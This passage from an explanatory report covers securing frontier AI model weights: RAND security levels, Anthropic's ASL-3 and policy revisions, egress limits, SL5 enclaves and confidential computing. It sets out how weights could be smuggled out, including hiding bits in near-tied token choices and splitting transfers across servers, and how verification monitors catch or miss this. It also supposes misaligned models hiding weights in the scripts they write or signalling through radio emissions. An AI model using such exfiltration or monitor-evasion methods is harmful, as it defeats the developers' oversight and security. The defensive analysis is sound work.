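RAND concedes that its output limits may stop working if dangerous abilities appear in much smaller models. Even under the 400-kilobyte limit, a 10-gigabyte model could be copied out in under three years, and a version cut to a quarter of that size in less than nine months.

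Keeping weights secret is also less useful against a state that could train a similar model itself. An OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, several times the reported training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A state with that much money would gain most from theft if it lacked the chips, know-how or time to train its own model. SL5 is therefore easiest to justify for a model much more capable than any its likely thieves could download or build.

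## 2025: Two-person approval and limits on outbound traffic

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules first published in 2023, required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

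Some of these protections restrict what customers can get the model to do, and the rest are meant to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or related tasks. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements, but Anthropic did not report their suggestions, so the public must rely mostly on the company's own account of how well the controls work.

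### A request for access to the weights

Suppose a researcher needs to load a checkpoint to find out why a model fails at some task. Under Anthropic's system, the researcher has to authenticate with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person then has to approve that particular request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A thief with only the researcher's password can't get past the security key. An attacker who has taken over the researcher's computer might use the key while it is plugged in, but still has to give a reason that convinces a colleague. Because access expires, few people have it at any moment, so the security team has fewer accounts to watch.

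Two-person approval can fail if the second person stops reading requests, as someone who approves dozens of similar ones a week may do, or if two employees agree to steal the weights together. Anthropic did not report how many requests approvers refuse, which would help show whether the review is more than a formality. It said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

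Two-party approval had been part of Anthropic's plan for ASL-3 since October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The plan also included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and fake weights as traps. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake checkpoint, so trying to open one is a strong sign of an intruder.

### Laptops, code and partners' data centres

Many attacks start on an employee's laptop, so Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its devices. According to Anthropic, this blocks simpler malware. It probably does less against malicious code that runs inside an approved program. For example, the packages that spread Mini Shai-Hulud in 2026 ran in ordinary programming tools that a software company would normally approve.

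The approval process for people's requests also doesn't cover the serving machines, which load the weights automatically. Anyone who can change the code on those machines could make it copy the weights elsewhere without asking for access. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to the most sensitive code and assigns particular teams to own critical parts of it. Programmers must also sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, to save time.

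Anthropic's models also run in other companies' data centres. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor login, code review by several people, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, logs, and approval before anyone deploys a model. The list covers the right subjects, but outsiders can't tell from it how Anthropic checks that a partner complies.

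### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Like the output limits RAND proposed, an egress limit slows down an attacker who has got past all these controls, because the weights are large and take a long time to transfer at a limited rate. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and published no figures, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB). Copying it out of the network at 10 megabytes per second (MB/s) takes about 28 hours, which could fall on a weekend when few people are watching. At 100 kilobytes per second (kB/s), it takes about 116 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

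The lower limit might suit a research network, but not a popular public service. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends 4 MB/s of text to its customers. A limit of 100 kB/s would block more than 97% of that text. Such a service needs a limit above 4 MB/s, and at that speed a terabyte can leave the network in less than three days.

| Case | Rate available to the thief | Amount to move | Time |
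|---|---|---|---|
| Loose limit | 10 MB/s | 1 TB | 28 hours |
| Tight limit | 100 kB/s | 1 TB | 116 days |
| Tight limit, weights compressed to a quarter | 100 kB/s | 250 GB | 29 days |
| Tight limit on each of 100 exits | 10 MB/s in total | 1 TB | 28 hours |
| Theft hidden in 1% of the service's text | 40 kB/s | 1 TB | 289 days |
| The same, with compressed weights | 40 kB/s | 250 GB | 72 days |

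Compression helps the thief more than the table suggests, because every extra day is another chance to get caught. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a theft through a public API, roughly based on GPT-4. If the defenders have a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 2% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 116 days succeeds about 10% of the time. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size cuts the theft to 29 days and raises the chance of success to about 56%. Compression may make the stolen copy work less well, but a thief may accept a loss of quality that a business would not.

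A thief can also split the model across many servers. If 10,000 servers each send out a different ten-thousandth of it, each sends only 100 megabytes, which takes less than 17 minutes at 100 kB/s. As with RAND's quotas for individual researchers, the company also has to limit the combined total.

Thieves can instead send data so slowly that the traffic looks normal. Under the formula above, this doesn't help if the daily chance of detection falls only in proportion to the speed. A theft at half the speed takes twice as long, so the overall chance of detection stays about the same. But many alarms go off only above some threshold, and below it the chance of detection may fall to almost nothing. Counting the total data sent over several months makes slow theft harder. A very slow theft may also be pointless, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

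Defenders can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights do. If a service could compress its text to an eighth of its size before sending it out of the data centre, the 4 MB/s in the example would fall to 0.5 MB/s. A limit at that level would increase the time needed to steal a terabyte from under three days to 23. The paper also suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected network, which would write the full text for the customer. This would allow a much lower limit, but the customer would depend on the weaker model to turn a few bits into a good answer.

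### Checking that the output came from the model

A limit on traffic volume can't distinguish answers from stolen data. An attacker who controls a serving machine can hide weights in ordinary-looking text. For example, where "big" and "large" would be equally natural, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. An accomplice with a normal customer account then collects the answers and reads off the bits. Filters that search for strange strings or unnatural wording would probably miss this.

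Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed detecting weight exfiltration by rerunning some requests. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, another machine should pick the same tokens. The company logs all three along with the answer, and a separate, trusted machine checks a random sample. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the machine can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

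Even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different tokens from the same seed. Chips round numbers off and add them in an order that depends on how busy they are, so two tokens with almost equal scores can swap places. The checking machine therefore estimates how likely an uncompromised machine would be to produce each token with that seed, and flags very unlikely ones. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice between tokens that are likely enough not to be flagged.

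In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, this limited the thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, with false alarms below 1%. For a 1 TB model and a service that sends about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. For the example service sending 4 MB/s, 0.5% is 20 kB/s. At that rate, a full copy would take about 19 months, and a copy compressed to a quarter of its size would take nearly five.

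These figures apply only to thieves who want to avoid an alarm. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed could use thousands of servers and finish the theft before anyone responds, so the company still needs a hard limit on total outbound traffic. The method also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the logs or the checking machine, predict which answers it will check, or send information in other ways, such as through the timing of the answers. It doesn't protect against someone physically taking a hard drive.

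A single odd token is weak evidence, and a patient thief may never produce a very odd one. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combined evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1, raises it when an answer contains mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding, lowers it otherwise, and sounds an alarm at 200. They set it up so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs, provided honest traffic behaves as it did during calibration.

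The monitor caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. A simple alarm based on the 2025 method missed all of these thefts and flagged all the honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine evidence over time, so this comparison tests one simple way of using their method, not the best possible one.

A thief who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can work out where two tokens are almost tied and hide data only there. The monitor detected some of these thefts, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none of them within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would leak about 3.8 kB/s. Stealing a terabyte would take more than eight years, or about two years if the data were compressed to a quarter of its size.

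Even that leak is enough to expose a password or an encryption key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, which might be only a few long answers. Companies shouldn't rely on egress limits to protect keys, and should keep keys off serving machines wherever possible. Both research teams included an Anthropic employee, but they tested only small open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

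### Who the standard left out

ASL-3 was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded state attackers who specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excluded insiders bribed or pressured by a state, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

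ASL-3 is therefore weaker than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders. The two-party system makes theft harder for a researcher who can request access, but Anthropic didn't promise that it would be enough to prevent such theft.

Anthropic broadened the exclusion of insiders on May 14, 2025, about a week before it announced the ASL-3 protections. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk behind ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, which uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards, than from theft by one of a small number of employees.

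Critics replied that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so defences that can't stop an employee with access may not stop a criminal group that has hijacked the employee's computer. The standard still covered criminal groups. Anthropic didn't say how many people the exclusion applied to. Some critics suspected from the timing that the company had been about to miss its own standard. That is possible, but there is no public evidence that it had failed to meet the old version.

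### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, November 2025) argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the revised policy. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could physically reach the machines, change the access records and copy the weights from memory. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, and the policy made no exception for spies at Anthropic's own partners.

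Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including partners' clouds. He later added that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders, and doubted that executives there would approve such a theft.

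Habryka objected that nearly everyone would read "insider" as someone who works for Anthropic. He thought the exclusion could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people under Karnofsky's definition, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would expect. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. He later replied that he considered partner staff with physical but not authorised access to be in scope. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details.

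Habryka's reading fits the wording better, because the policy defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees". If partner staff without authorised access are in scope, whether Anthropic met the standard depends on how well the partners' machines resist someone with physical access, and nobody has published the evidence needed to judge that. The practical risk also seems fairly small. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

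### What other companies promised

Anthropic's commitments were more detailed than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written promises and cover much more than security, so a company with a low score may still protect its weights well.

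Four of Anthropic's main competitors made quite different security promises in their 2025 policies:

| Company | Security commitment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommends protection in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Requires strong security controls for models with "High" capability; for "Critical" capability, halts development until it has defined sufficient controls |
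| Meta | Limits access to high-risk models to a core research team; for critical risks, stops development and limits access to a few experts |
| xAI | Aims to stop theft by a motivated attacker who is not backed by a state |

Only Google DeepMind named a RAND level designed to stop state attackers, and only as a recommendation. It also warned that its measures might protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI described controls such as least privilege and independent audits but did not tie them to a RAND level. Meta promised to protect critical-risk models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves much of the decision to Meta. xAI's promise is the easiest to understand, but it does not cover the strongest attackers.

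These policies change often, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. They also warned that if companies measure their own risk against their competitors', they could all lower their standards.

### Why SL4 became a recommendation

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to stronger security for more capable models. If a model could dramatically speed up AI development, Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 in detail.

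Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" became an industry recommendation for models that could help expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund ambitious security research. It also planned to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats.

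Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one careful company paused to improve its protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Governments had acted slowly, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost but thought that higher levels might be impossible without help from others, citing, for example, RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible.

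That example is better evidence against promising SL5 than against promising SL4, because RAND did not call SL4 impossible. The argument about other companies is stronger. If a state can steal a similar model from a less protected competitor, SL4 at Anthropic does little to stop that state from getting the capability, even though Anthropic bears the full cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps SL4 as a recommendation. Under the policy, the security a developer needs depends on the strongest likely attackers who are not themselves bound by credible safety rules. For models that can automate AI research, the policy also recommends controls against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. ASL-3 had excluded such insiders in 2025.

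The policy does make some conditional promises about such models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better measure at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. The first two conditions may be hard to confirm, since companies keep their unreleased models and the details of their security secret.

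In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. The old policy already had an exception that let Anthropic relax its protections if competitors had weaker ones. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

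Williams and Freund still worried that a company may attract very little public criticism for missing a recommendation, compared with breaking a clear promise. They also worried that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. If the real problem was that companies couldn't act alone, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

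The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Developers have to make a good argument that a model is safe, but Anthropic decides what counts as a good argument, and a company can usually convince itself if it wants to badly enough. This problem is smaller for security than for most other parts of the policy, because RAND's levels include specific measures that an outside team can test. A promise to reach SL4 by a certain date would have been fairly easy to check.

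The lack of a date matters because SL4 takes a long time to build. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed state-level protection in place before a model crossed the threshold, so it had a reason to start years ahead. A company that waits for its competitors to make the same commitment could finish the model long before the data centre meant to protect it is ready.

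## Early 2026: Isolated networks and protected chips against state attackers

Because protection against states takes so long to build, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant to let AI companies reach SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to.

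Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists the team, which includes IST's head, Philip Reiner. The group had about 40 members when Thiergart gave the talk *Security* in May 2025, and by the time of the draft its technical track alone had 100. The contributors thanked in the draft include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and it binds no company.

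### The attacker and the form of the standard

The draft assumes the strongest attacker RAND describes, a leading state that can assign 1,000 experts to one operation and spend years and up to $1 billion on it. The state can also use its infrastructure and access built up over decades.

The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its AI research, which would earn more and more of its money by using its best model internally and less by selling access to it. This assumption makes the design much easier, because the protected network can exclude anything the public can reach. RAND had found SL5 especially hard to achieve for a model that answers customers over the internet. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to keep a copy somewhere less secure.

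In the draft, a "covered model" is any model the company decides needs SL5. The draft also protects research methods and software, the data that goes into covered models and the answers they give. It counts misaligned models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures designed specifically for them.

The standard is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's rules have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One rule, for example, requires two people to approve whatever commands the organisation chooses. Under the overlay, AI companies would concentrate on operations that involve covered models or the keys protecting them. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add.

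This version adds guidance to 43 controls, which aren't enough for SL5 by themselves. Companies are also expected to follow most of the rules in existing US government standards for high-security systems.

### A network inside a network

The SL5 Network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Researchers, training machines and internal services all work inside it. It can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link uses two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

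This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the covered models and the systems that must read their weights directly. Each enclave has to fit in one building.

| Area | What it holds | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Outside data that the company has not yet screened | Passes data to internal systems only after screening |
| SL5 Network | Researchers' machines, less sensitive models, experiments | No outside network, only encrypted links to the company's other SL5 sites |
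| Weight enclave | Covered models and the systems that read their weights | A link to the SL5 Network with a limit on outbound data, and encrypted disks for larger transfers |

An enclave runs only programs on an allowlist, and the company has to test and cryptographically sign each program first. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type a command, look at the result and type another. This is much stricter than RAND's sealed room, where researchers could run any code.

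Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder who takes over every computer inside still can't raise the limit, because no software controls it. The draft gives no figure, since the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long a theft should be made to take. According to the draft, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that legitimate work requires.

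Data from outside first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic detectors look for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks and other hostile content in anything a model might read, including code and configuration files. If they flag something, it stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it. The company keeps samples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the detector checked which data, so that it can recheck old data when the detectors improve.

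The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have no windows if safety codes allow it, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors to stop anyone from slipping in behind another person. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which spies could otherwise pick up from a distance. According to the paper, an advanced model might even learn to send messages by varying these signals. Racks that process covered models need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion.

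Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on weights, and at least one of them must have the highest clearance. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key between them. Neither half of the key works alone, so an administrator who can edit the access rules still can't bypass the second person.

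### Why a model's experiment runs outside the enclave

Suppose a researcher uses an internal API to ask the company's strongest model, which runs in an enclave, whether small models learn faster when they see easy examples first. The model reasons for 100,000 tokens and then writes a 3,000-token training script. The server removes the reasoning and sends out the script. At about 4 bytes a token, that uses 12 kilobytes of the outbound limit instead of 412.

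The script then runs in a confined environment in the wider SL5 Network, such as a virtual machine with few permissions. It trains and compares several small models. These models stay outside the enclave, and a short summary of the results goes back in for the strongest model to read.

If the script ran inside the enclave, code that no human had fully reviewed would run close to the weights. The model that wrote it might have read poisoned data or be misaligned. The rule about signed code would block the script, but staff would then have to test and sign every experiment, and a model could write hundreds a day. Running experiments outside the enclave avoids the wait for signing and keeps unreviewed code out.

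A malicious model could still hide pieces of its weights in the scripts it writes. The outbound limit keeps those pieces small, and they would arrive on machines with no internet connection. To reduce traffic further, the strongest model could send out only a general plan, and a weaker model could write the code.

This arrangement doesn't work for every experiment. Someone who wants to fine-tune the strongest model or study its internal computations needs its weights, so that work has to happen in the enclave with signed code.

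### How a protected chip receives the weights

Even in an enclave, somebody maintains the machines, and most companies today rent theirs from a cloud provider. Encrypting the weights on disks and cables doesn't fully protect them from the people who maintain the machines. According to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because the calculations need direct access to them.

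Confidential computing keeps decrypted data in a part of the machine that the operator can't read. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret for its H100 chip, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works, partly by intercepting messages between the chip's components. For this, the H100 needs an Intel or AMD CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, with similar protection.

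The process begins with a measured start-up, in which the CPU starts a confidential virtual machine and records a fingerprint of the software it loads. The virtual machine is a separate system whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the operator never gets. The AI chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its internal software before running it.

The next step is attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip uses a key derived from it to sign a report on its identity and state. The CPU signs its own report. Anyone with the manufacturers' public certificates can check that the reports came from real hardware and that the software is the expected version.

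The model's owner keeps the decryption key on a separate key server, which checks both reports and sends the key to the confidential virtual machine if they are correct. If someone has changed the software, the fingerprint doesn't match and the weights stay encrypted. The software company Fortanix points out that the usual checks rely on online services run by the chipmakers, so an air-gapped site needs a version that works offline.

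The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights. The connection between the CPU and the AI chip isn't trusted, so the two agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything that crosses it. The AI chip puts the weights in a protected region of its memory and blocks outside requests to read them.

Large models need several chips, which constantly exchange results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so confidential data has to take a slower route through the CPU. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protection to a whole rack.

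### What the cloud operator can still do

When all this works, a cloud administrator with full control of the host computer can't use that control to read the weights or customers' prompts. The administrator also can't secretly replace the program, because the key server wouldn't release the key. This would remove much of the concern about partners' staff in the dispute over Anthropic's security commitments, although staff who can physically open the machines remain a problem.

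Confidential computing doesn't stop the operator from switching the machine off. It also doesn't protect information that the approved program sends out by design. For example, a customer can still distil the model from its answers. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program may still have a flaw that lets an attacker in.

An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine gets everything, because that machine decrypts the weights and sends the AI chip its instructions. Gu and colleagues list flaws that researchers have found since 2022 in Intel's and AMD's versions.

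Sources disagree about whether Blackwell chips also encrypt the weights in their own memory. Chrapek and colleagues report that they do, but could not test a Blackwell chip in this mode. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CloakLM* that both generations only block access to the memory and leave the weights readable in it, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The study they cite for this tested only the H100. A company that expects state attackers should probably assume that the weights are readable in the chip's memory.

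### What the draft finds missing in current chips

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* criticises Blackwell because its memory protection and code checks depend on the CPU's protection. The standard calls for the AI chip to enforce both itself, so that it stays safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. It also calls for the chip to resist physical tampering, which the chipmakers exclude from their security guarantees. A chip might, for instance, erase its secrets when somebody opens it.

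Another gap is that an attacker could combine permitted operations to steal weights. Suppose a chip accepts only signed programs, including one that copies a block of memory and one that sends results to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls the order could copy weights into the results and send them out. Checking each signature doesn't prevent this, so the chip could also check that programs run in an approved order, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the company could merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together.

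Chipmakers can't add most of these features after production, so AI companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### Attacks with a soldering iron

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on an attack called TEE.fail, weeks after researchers had published two similar attacks. A small device placed between a computer's main memory and its socket records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a version built with second-hand parts for under $1,000.

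The attack works because of how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result as long as the key stays the same. Someone who watches the traffic can't read it directly, but can see when a value repeats. The researchers worked out a secret key by recognising these repeats during a calculation that used it.

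They did this with the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, on fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report for an unprotected computer. Chuang and colleagues combined false Intel reports with a genuine report from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer. The software they tested accepted the combination, although the model was running unprotected. The attack worked without breaking the NVIDIA chip itself, which supports the criticism in the draft about dependence on the CPU.

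The consequences go beyond the machine an attacker opens, because a key server that trusts any valid Intel report might send the decryption key to the attacker's own computer, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest checking that a machine is in a secure building, or accepting reports only from a list of processors known to be in one. A developer that knows exactly which machines it uses could adopt such a list fairly easily.

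Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. Intel also told the researchers that a software update can't fix the encryption, so the weakness will last until companies replace the processors. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the device by hand. That helps against outsiders but not against the data centre's own staff, though the draft's rules on escorts and two-person presence would make it harder for one of them to act alone.

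### What the protection costs

Confidential computing slows computers down, but the slowdown can be small on new chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same models on the same eight-chip computer with the protection on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One chip answering requests, with improved software | Under 1% |
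| Four chips answering requests | About 1.5% |
| Eight chips answering requests | About 3% |
| Eight chips training a model | 10 to 13% |
| One chip answering requests, with standard software | 34 to 39% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the AI chip. Each command to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because the CPU has to encrypt it. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single bundle removes nearly all of this delay. The standard software also left the chip idle until encrypted results reached the CPU, and a software change fixed that too.

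Encrypting data between chips causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It matters most in training, because the chips exchange so much data. A 100-day training run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also measured minimal slowdown when models answer requests. Neither result covers training on thousands of chips across many computers, which is how companies build their largest models. The eight-chip test also did not include the time for attestation and start-up.

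### Scrambling the memory instead

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in June 2026, makes stolen memory contents hard to reassemble without needing special hardware. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, continuous blocks, in the order the model uses them, so a thief who copies the raw memory can guess where each part of the model begins and ends.

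CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages. The serving program keeps a map of the pages, so it can still use the model normally. During loading, CloakLM also fills the connection between the CPU and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, over 90% of the weights lay in continuous stretches of memory, and the researchers could rebuild 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, less than 3% of the weights did, and the researchers couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Copying 48 gigabytes over the busy connection took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

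In a simulated attack that eavesdropped on the connection, the accuracy of a stolen yes-or-no classifier fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than chance. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. Answers were no slower as long as CloakLM rearranged the pages only about once every thousand steps.

These results probably overstate how well CloakLM would work against a state. The simulated thief tried one arrangement after another of the 32 pages that make up 64 megabytes, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible arrangements. A better attack might look for pairs of pages whose numbers fit together. There are only 992 ordered pairs, so if this worked, the thief could find the right arrangement quickly. The weights are still unencrypted, and a thief who has a copy can take as long as necessary. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder and expect attackers to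 adapt.

CloakLM also relies on the host computer having a trustworthy operating system and trustworthy software for managing virtual machines. It therefore offers little protection from a cloud operator who controls them, whereas confidential computing is designed mainly to provide that protection. The two methods can work together, with CloakLM adding an obstacle for someone who reads the chip's memory directly.

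Another possible addition, suggested in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), is to remove a small set of essential weights and store them separately, so that a stolen copy of the rest is useless. The paper tests this only on models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Questions the draft leaves open

The draft expresses doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. Applicants for the protected jobs would fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would interview people who know them. Staff with the highest clearance would go through new checks every 13 months. But a company can use only sources legally open to it, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees. The draft suggests that governments may have to help, for example by sharing information or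 passing new laws.

Screening outside data may be harder still. The draft acknowledges that the best available detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker. It also requires people to review what the detectors flag. If a company collects 10 billion documents and its detectors flag one in 10,000, a person who checks one document a minute for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to get through the million flagged ones. The draft lets companies review a sample instead. Reviewers also see mainly what the detectors have flagged, so a well-disguised attack may never reach them.

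The rules for enclaves could also prevent a company from training one model at several sites. Chips at different sites have to exchange updates constantly, but the draft forbids network links between enclaves and requires disks for large transfers. If a training step takes ten seconds, the model changes 8,640 times a day, but a daily delivery of disks lets the sites synchronise only once. The authors speculate that daily updates might be enough for some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. They aren't sure that encrypted long-distance links can be made safe from state attackers, but would consider changing the rule if someone could show this.

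An air gap can also fail through ordinary mistakes. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the attack routes. The enclaves would limit the damage from an accidental connection, because an intruder who got into the wider network would still face the outbound limit. But someone still has to notice such mistakes, and the draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. The draft leaves open whether this is as reliable as a government inspection.

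### The objection that isolation slows research

These rules would make research much less convenient. Someone studying a model's internal computations often tries a line of code, looks at the result and changes the line. If testing and signing the code took two hours each time, a person who now makes 50 attempts a day could make about four. Engineers also couldn't download a new software package or look something up online from a machine in the SL5 Network.

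The draft reduces the problem by allowing quick experiments outside the enclaves, which should cover much of the work on new training methods. Safety researchers who work on the strongest model would benefit less. The company could give them a library of signed tools for common measurements, but testing a new idea often requires a tool that nobody has written yet.

The proposal also doesn't call for companies to work this way today. A company could build the facilities and order the chips now, keep its current practices, and switch when its models become valuable enough to a state. This postpones most of the disruption, but the company would be tempted to delay the switch because it would slow researchers down just as the model was becoming most useful to them.

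## April 2026: Restricted models and access through contractors

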